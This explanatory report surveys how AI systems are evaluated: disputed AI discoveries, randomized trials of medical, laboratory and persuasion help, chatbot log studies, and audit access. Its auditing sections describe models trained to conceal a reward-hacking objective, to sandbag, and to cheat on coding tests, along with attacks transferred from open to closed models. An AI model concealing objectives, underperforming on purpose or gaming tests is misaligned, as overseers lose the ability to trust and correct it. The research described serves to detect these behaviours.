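On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a repeating DNA pattern beside the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. About 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes and found the system after 21 hours, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

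Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system could represent a new gene-editing mechanism, but the company has not determined what it does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved in the work, described the results as very interesting but preliminary. No journal had reviewed the work.

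Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

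Both accounts could be true. Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group recognised that pattern more than a year ago. Dated drafts could show that his group was first, but not that Claude learned about the system from him, because two groups can find the same thing independently.

NDTV reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. Outsiders can't rule it out, because they would need training records and full logs of the agents' work. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic has not published its precise prompts, which would help show how much direction its scientists gave.

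### Checked and unchecked proofs

OpenAI faces a similar dispute over its claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians allege the company used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. On 6 October 2026, a month after announcing that result, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results.

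When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, it did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success (Willison, 2026). For the October release, it gave some indication of how often the model had failed by saying it had posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

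Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate (it comes to 9 percent), because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of those may be wrong. OpenAI also chose the problems, whereas *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures drawn at random from those that mathematicians have proposed.

*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning for these results, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about the August proofs.

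Mismatches are easy to miss. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who overlooks this can write a statement that looks like the open problem but is much easier to prove. A formal check also doesn't establish whether a result is new. It would have accepted the proofs that borrowed from Schwartz without credit if their steps were correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses such cases to argue for separate tests of novelty.

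Human readers have to check the other results. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These numbers don't give an error rate, because outside mathematicians had had almost no time to check the papers, and OpenAI says it found the faults in its own audit.

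Most early outside verdicts were about the release as a whole. The independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings. A mathematician writing for Information Age reports that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The writer also asked ChatGPT, whose opinion needs checking too, and it called one of the major results a "serious hallucination".

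OpenAI's record since the Erdős episode is a reason to take the manuscripts seriously. In May 2026, the company announced a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would recommend the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. Bloom, who had corrected Weil in 2025, called the ten August results "big news", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Good proofs in May and August make a claim in October more credible, but they don't show that any particular manuscript is correct.

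### One success, many failures

A single verified success proves that a system reached a result under the stated conditions. It doesn't show how often the system would do so again. Failures are harder to interpret. If a system has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the probability that $n$ attempts all fail is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds at a task 26 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row. Ten straight failures are therefore reasonable evidence that the success rate is below about 26 percent, but not that it is zero. They are also weak evidence about how the same model would perform with more time or different software.

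*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes three mathematicians' search for a new algebraic proof of a known result in geometry. They gave GPT-6 Astra Pro many rounds of mathematical guidance in its ordinary web interface, but it did not find a proof. Pharos, a harness that runs many copies of GPT-6 Astra, then found one in just under 20 hours without human help. It established 273 intermediate facts and used four of them. An auditor who had tried only the web interface could have accurately reported that the model failed, but not that it was unable to solve the problem.

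A failure is more informative when the system had resources left. The Opus 4.8 agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have made their papers succeed, though better software or a newer model might have.

The result can also depend on which part of the work the auditor asks for. In *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026), a mathematician lists what GPT-6 Astra contributed to a proof. The model supplied an entire key step, including the statement and proof of a lemma. It did not come up with a lower bound that had led the mathematician to the main theorem, even when asked for bounds of that kind, but it could prove the bound once given the statement. That would be a success on First Proof, which supplies the statements, but a failure on a test of whether a model can find the right thing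 to prove.

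## Trials and records of people using the systems

Medical advice from a chatbot helps only if the patient mentions the right symptoms, understands the answer and acts on it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. An auditor has to study the people making such decisions to find out whether chatbots improve them.

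### What random assignment adds

The simplest study would compare people who consult a chatbot with people who don't. Suppose 60 percent of people who asked a chatbot about a headache went to hospital, compared with 40 percent of people with headaches who didn't ask. The chatbot's advice may have led more people to go, or people with worse headaches may have been more likely to ask.

If the auditor instead tosses a coin to decide who gets the chatbot, bad headaches should be about equally common in both groups. So should everything else that affects the decision, including things the auditor never thought to measure. The estimated effect of access is then the difference between the groups' average outcomes:

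$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{access}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no access}}$$

Researchers count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even people who hardly use the chatbot, because those who choose to use it heavily may differ from the rest. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to the chatbot, which can be smaller than the effect of using it well.

### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

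Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a trial of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). The team recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

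| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People given a model did no better than the control group. Because the team assigned the groups at random, this comparison is the trial's evidence about the effect of access to a model. The fall from 94.9 to under 34.5 percent, which has drawn more attention, compares two different tasks. The models alone received the whole scenario as the doctors had written it, while the participants had to decide what to type and what to believe.

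The drop is much smaller for the course of action, because the models did poorly on that question even without a human involved. A participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still often have made the wrong choice.

The team studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. Participants often left out important facts. One described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but did not say where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion. The right answer was gallstones, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a republished New York Times report. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users entered. Models often mixed good and bad recommendations, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) says users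 struggled to tell them apart.

Two other participants had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", and it suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o said to go to the emergency room. Bean attributes the difference to very small words, which is only partly fair because a sudden onset is itself a warning sign of bleeding on the brain. But the first message also mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which should have been enough for the model to ask how the headache began.

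The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. A person in pain can say where it hurts without looking it up. But the participants had a written list of symptoms doctors considered relevant, which real patients don't have.

Access to a model can help people who know more medicine. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. Training is a plausible reason for the contrast between the two trials, because a medical student is more likely to know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to reject. But the trials don't show that training explains the contrast, since their cases and tasks were also different.

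### Whether newer models change the result

OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-4o used in the Oxford trial. The company told the New York Times that its current models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. These are OpenAI's own claims, and whether a model asks the right questions matters more than how often it asks them.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond to a patient's first, vague message. In July 2026 they ran four scripted cases through models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 12 conversations. In one case, the patient first says he is throwing up and may have food poisoning. He mentions only later that he takes insulin for diabetes and has skipped it. This suggests ketoacidosis, which also featured in the ChatGPT Health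 vignettes.

In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Most first replies also asked several useful questions, but a patient who feels sick may stop reading at the advice to eat toast and bananas, before reaching them. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. All three began with emergency warning signs when the patient's opening message was "chest hurt", so the problem was worst when the first message sounded harmless.

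Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction that told the models to ask the most important questions before giving advice. Self-care advice no longer came first in any of the 12 conversations, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. The instruction improved the order of the conversation more reliably than its content. The study is enough to identify this weakness, but not to estimate how often it affects patients, because it used four cases and no human users.

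A much larger study by Google supports the idea that the model should lead the interview. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five chat agents. One agent let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis or while working towards one. The researchers counted an agent as correct if its list of five possible conditions included the diagnosis the user had received from a clinician. The four agents that interviewed the user were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the one that didn't.

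This is good evidence that the way an agent conducts a conversation affects its accuracy, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford result. Every participant talked to an AI, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with a search engine. Breda and colleagues also scored the agent's list of diagnoses, whereas Bean and colleagues scored the conclusions people drew. The user-guided agent ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer new when the study ended in April 2026. Finding out whether newer models help the public would require repeating the Oxford trial with them, including the control group.

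### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on some written tests of biology laboratory knowledge, and biosecurity researchers fear that these models could teach novices to make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written scores carry over to laboratory work.

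Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers. Participants used a harmless stand-in to work on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

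The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models completed it (5.2 percent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes among the people with models would have reversed the order of the groups.

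The trial was large enough for the success rates the researchers expected, 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with models. But there were so few successes that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of no effect.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, access to models multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice with only the internet had a 20 percent chance, a model would raise it to about 28 percent, with an interval of 15 to 52 percent. The interval for the multiplier includes 1, the value for no effect, so it doesn't establish a benefit. It makes a very large average benefit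 unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible. The team also planned this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the original comparison, so it deserves less confidence than a test chosen in advance.

Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing. Among everyone in the trial, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant. The second comparison is weaker because it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. If access to models affected who stayed, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

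The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps. For 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without. The models gave good step-by-step instructions, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task. A novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

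The results apply to models from mid-2025, used by people with four hours' training in using them. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate for leading models, since newer models, better software and more practised users could all raise the success rate. The trial provided the laboratory and materials, which a novice working alone would have to obtain.

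### Persuaders with £1,000 at stake

In the medical and laboratory trials, the user had to get useful help from a model. In a persuasion trial, the model tries to change the user's mind, so it matters much less whether the user knows what to ask. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations.

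In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers matched each participant with a partner at random. Some participants talked to ChatGPT about a neutral subject instead. The team used this control group to subtract any change that came from answering the question twice or from chatting to an AI at all.

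| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Beating ordinary online workers would be weak evidence about political campaigns, which can hire professionals. All the groups except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the AI in that experiment still did 4.1 points better.

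The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restrictions also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling when a partner had got things wrong. Because the restrictions changed both length and speed, the experiment can't prove that the claims themselves caused the AI's advantage. The chat software also prevented people from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaign worker could do.

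In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence. A conversation with a professional canvasser, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, raised it by 6.6 pence. Giving away real money is stronger evidence than a rating on a scale, although people may treat an unexpected bonus differently from their savings.

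The effects had mostly faded when the team contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the team offered participants a new £1 after about four and a half months, those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share than the others. An auditor who had measured only the immediate change would have greatly overstated the lasting influence of one conversation. Many participants in the first three experiments had several conversations, usually on different issues, but the researchers left it to future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

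### All the conversations with one chatbot

Records of ordinary use show what people choose to do with a system, whereas participants in trials are given tasks they might never have chosen. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examines all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of regular operation of jAImes, a free German chatbot that answers from a collection of 221 documents. The study isn't quite an outside audit, because the developer and the president of the foundation that runs the chatbot are among the researchers. But two neurologists with no ties to either made the final decisions about serious errors.

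A separate language model first rated every conversation, and it rated 88.6 percent of them good. A human reviewer then checked the conversations that the model had flagged or that users had complained about, and passed 45 to the neurologists, who confirmed five critical failures. Three involved users who had written explicitly about suicidal thoughts. In two of these, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but didn't follow its crisis procedure properly. In the third, the user had recently been diagnosed with Parkinson's, and the chatbot gave no crisis contacts.

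The developer had written instructions for this situation, and clinicians had tested the chatbot informally for months without finding the fault. After the study period, the team strengthened the crisis procedure and retested the conversation, and the chatbot responded as intended.

The neurologists also read 100 conversations drawn at random from the 1,803 that the rating model had classified as good. Four contained critical errors, such as an unsuitable drug recommendation for dementia in Parkinson's disease. This gives an estimated rate of 4 percent (95 percent interval 1.6 to 9.8 percent), or about 72 of the 1,803 conversations (roughly 29 to 177). There were probably many more serious errors among these conversations than among the few that the software had flagged, and the team would have missed this without the random sample.

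### What the logs leave out

Nobody knows what happened to the person who received no crisis contacts. The chatbot collects no names, so the team couldn't follow up, and the team analysed the conversations only after the study period had ended. Lange and colleagues reconsidered the anonymity after finding this case but kept it, because people may speak more freely about stigmatised problems when nobody can identify them. The records therefore show what users typed but not whether they took the wrong drug or called a helpline. In 42 percent of the conversations the user sent a single message, perhaps because the answer was good enough or because it was useless.

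There was also no comparison group. Some of these users would otherwise have searched the web or asked in a forum, and could have found worse advice there. Counting the chatbot's errors can't show whether using it left them better or worse off.

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker where users could pick either a questionnaire or a chat. If chat users were more likely to say they would see a doctor, the chat might have persuaded them, or people who were already more worried might have picked it. The second possibility is selection bias, which collecting more sessions would not remove. The logs also record what people said they intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

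Outsiders rarely get a company's logs, so some collect conversations from volunteers. For WildChat, released in 2024, researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record and publish their chats, and gathered about a million conversations. European data protection law also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which they can donate to researchers. Both methods let outsiders study real requests without the developer's cooperation. But people who know that strangers will read their chats may avoid discussing an illness or a divorce, and donors can leave out whatever embarrasses them. Such collections are useful for finding kinds of request that an auditor had not thought of, but much less reliable for estimating how common those requests are.

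Removing names doesn't make a conversation safe to publish, because people paste in letters, medical reports and emails that identify them or somebody else. Lange and colleagues withheld their logs for this reason. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because they contained personal data and partly because anyone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labelled by how well they persuaded people. Other researchers can check the calculations in both studies but can't read the withheld conversations.

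### Cause, frequency and rare harm

| Question | Randomized trial | Complete records of use |
|---|---|---|
| Did access change what people did? | Yes, it can answer this for the people and tasks in the trial | Not without a comparable group that lacked access |
| How often does a fault occur in ordinary use? | Usually not, since researchers choose the tasks | Yes, for one product and period, if reviewers recognise the fault |
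| Does a rare, serious harm occur? | Only by luck, unless the trial is enormous | Yes, if someone searches all the records |

Researchers can't ethically recruit people in a suicidal crisis and assign half of them to an untested chatbot. Trials can also miss rare harms. If a harm occurs in one of every 2,000 conversations, a trial in which 1,000 people each have one conversation has about a 61 percent chance of missing it. Reading a small sample of logs can miss rare harms too. A random sample of 100 Parkinson's conversations would have had about a 5 percent chance of including the one without crisis contacts. The automated search found that conversation because it covered all 2,035, but it missed errors that only a neurologist would recognise.

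Records can also show what share of ordinary use each type of case makes up, information that the physicians who graded ChatGPT Health lacked. In the Parkinson's study, 45.7 percent of conversations concerned medication and users rarely asked about research, so errors about drugs deserve more attention than errors about research.

A study can combine the two methods. Google's symptom study randomly assigned different agents to people with real symptoms who were using an ordinary app. An operator could similarly test crisis messages by showing each person one of two approved wordings at random and counting how many people tap a helpline link. This would show which wording gets more taps, but not whether anyone who tapped got help.

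## How access and independence change what an audit finds

An operator can compare two crisis messages because it controls its own product. Outsiders usually have only black-box access, and Casper and colleagues argue that many faults are undetectable with such access.

A chatbot can receive far more messages than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble and may miss the rare one that does. Testing can therefore prove that a fault exists, but not that it is absent. A company that knows the test questions can also train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

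With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to a message would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first calculated on an openly released model and then worked on the closed models too. The auditor can also train the model further on a few harmful examples. If a forbidden ability returns after very little training, the developer had suppressed it without removing it.

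Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Prompting it gives her only examples of its answers, while white-box access lets her check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If she finds no difference, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of good answers, though her method may have been too weak to detect one. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

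Outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide where to look. If she learns that the developer tested the model thoroughly in English but barely in Slovak, she can start with Slovak.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because a system's answers are concrete evidence about that system. Its claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Still, an auditor who studies only the weights has no direct evidence of what a patient would read on the screen.

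### Hiding a flaw for auditors to find

Researchers can test these arguments by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and conceal that it was doing so. The model also began exploiting errors that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

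Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model for revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team had only black-box access and failed to identify the objective.

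The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The invented documents were also a very large clue for anyone who found them, and a flaw that arose by accident might leave nothing so explicit.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The auditors could not identify the sandbagging models with black-box access alone. The exercise used ten models and one team of auditors, who could not repeat it once they knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues therefore give no detection rates and recommend such exercises mainly for exposing weaknesses in auditing methods.

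### An agent that can repeat the audit

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start again each time without remembering the answer. In versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

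The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
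| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on those trained with documents and the weaker method against confessions. They lowered it by more than three percentage points on models trained with the stronger method.

This seems to contradict the exercise by Marks and colleagues, but much of the difference may come from how well the agent used its evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder gave a useful clue by picking out activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The "honesty" tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and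 the agent followed these false leads.

"Black-box" access here also includes more than a chatbot subscription provides. Ordinary chat apps don't let users write the first words of the model's answer or make the model write the user's next message, so the relevant figure for a subscriber is closer to 35.5 than to 58 percent.

Planting a flaw in a model doesn't guarantee that the model will show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a comparison of 13 AuditBench models with an unaltered Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour both in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unaltered model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. Still, an auditor who finds nothing in a model that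 rarely misbehaves has not necessarily done a bad job.

### Planted flaws in stroke predictions

Black-box access worked much better in a test on medical prediction models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models, none of them language models, on records from a large stroke trial. Each used 25 items of information, such as age and blood pressure, to predict a patient's risk of death or dependency.

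Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each model. The first underestimated the risk for a particular group, so that a patient whose risk should have been 50 percent got 27 percent. The second treated a known risk factor as protective. The third had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could request unlimited predictions but couldn't see inside the models, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24, though they knew which kinds to look for.

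The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60 percent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small jumps. About 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. *AuditBench* would not have revealed this weakness, because it didn't penalize its agent for nine wrong guesses as long as the tenth was right.

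A stroke model is easier to audit than a language model because an auditor can systematically vary its 25 inputs, but can't test every way of describing a headache. Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights for two of the neural networks, which barely improved its description of what the networks computed. Access to weights therefore seems to add little when queries can cover the possible inputs well, which they rarely can for language models.

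### Changing gender inside the model

Race and gender are hard to vary in a prompt, because a name or a dialect conveys other information too. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed them inside the model instead. To find how a model represents gender, they compared its internal activity on sentences with feminine and masculine language. This gave them a direction, $v$, called a steering vector. For each test case, they removed the gender signal already present, which left neutral activity $h_0$, and then added a chosen amount:

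$$h' = h_0 + \lambda v$$

They varied $\lambda$ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) and ran the rest of the model from $h'$. If the answers rise or fall steadily with $\lambda$, the model's decision depends on gender. The bias score is the slope of the answers against $\lambda$.

In one of four simulated tasks, small open models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were bad credit risks. Negative scores in the table mean the model judged women to be better risks than men. The first column contains slopes and the others contain differences between groups in percentage points, so the first column's values are only roughly comparable in size to the rest.

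| Model | Steering | The word "female" or "male" | Most strongly gendered names | Names at least 90% one gender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, adapted for finance | −3.66 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

An auditor who changed only the word for gender in the prompt would have found almost no bias in Llama 3.1, but steering indicated a substantial one. When Cyberey and colleagues ran the test with names, the most strongly gendered names produced a gap of 4.26 points, which showed that ordinary text can trigger the bias steering had indicated. Steering also correctly predicted that the finance model would favour women, although the first prompt test had suggested the opposite.

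But steering matched the effect of the most strongly gendered names better than that of typical ones. For names whose bearers are at least 90 percent male or female, which many applicants have, Llama's gap was only about a quarter of the steering score. A large steering score is therefore a good reason to write more prompts, but it doesn't predict how differently the model would treat a bank's customers.

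The results on race are harder to interpret. Cyberey and colleagues tested Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, on hypothetical trials adapted from Hofmann and colleagues. The conviction rate was 2.9 points higher for defendants who used African American English than for those who used standardized English, while the steering score was 19.7. A steering vector from a different dataset gave a score of 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants than for white ones.

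Cyberey and colleagues regard such contradictions between prompt tests as a weakness of black-box auditing. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how strongly the model associates race with guilt. But both results matter to a lawyer using the product, because the model may respond one way if she quotes her client and another if she mentions his race.

Most of the auditors in these experiments were machine learning researchers or AI agents. Liu and Yang, the exception, work at a medical university and its hospital, but they had an AI do the auditing. None of the experiments compares what a physician or a linguist finds with and without deeper access. Such specialists might gain more from documents than from weights. For example, if the Mount Sinai team had seen the rules that trigger ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, it might not have needed to guess why a normal blood test made the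 banner disappear.

### Permission to test

Even black-box access depends on the company's permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much research into safety faults, such as attempts to get around safeguards. A physician who types in asthma cases probably has little to worry about, but someone who checks whether a chatbot will give a suicidal user dangerous instructions may have to send messages that the terms forbid.

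As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it plagiarised existing images, without giving a warning or reason. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and a company can block new accounts that use the same credit card or email address.

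These accounts come from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations, so they don't show how common suspensions were. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. They also note that their sample leaves out people the rules had discouraged from starting. The policies they reviewed date from early 2024 and may have changed since.

Some companies run researcher access programmes, which can offer free use or deeper access. The company chooses who gets in, which gives it influence over who does the research. Some applicants never hear back, and Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

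The proposal consists of two promises by companies, called safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules, such as respecting privacy and reporting faults promptly. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Meta and Anthropic already had legal protections for security research, but each reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith, so researchers couldn't rely much on these protections. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own protection to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear.

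A company may reasonably object that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Outside approval would make it harder for a company to favour certain researchers, unless it accepted only a few friendly universities. A company that offers a legal safe harbour can waive its own right to sue, but it can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

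### Where to send a fault

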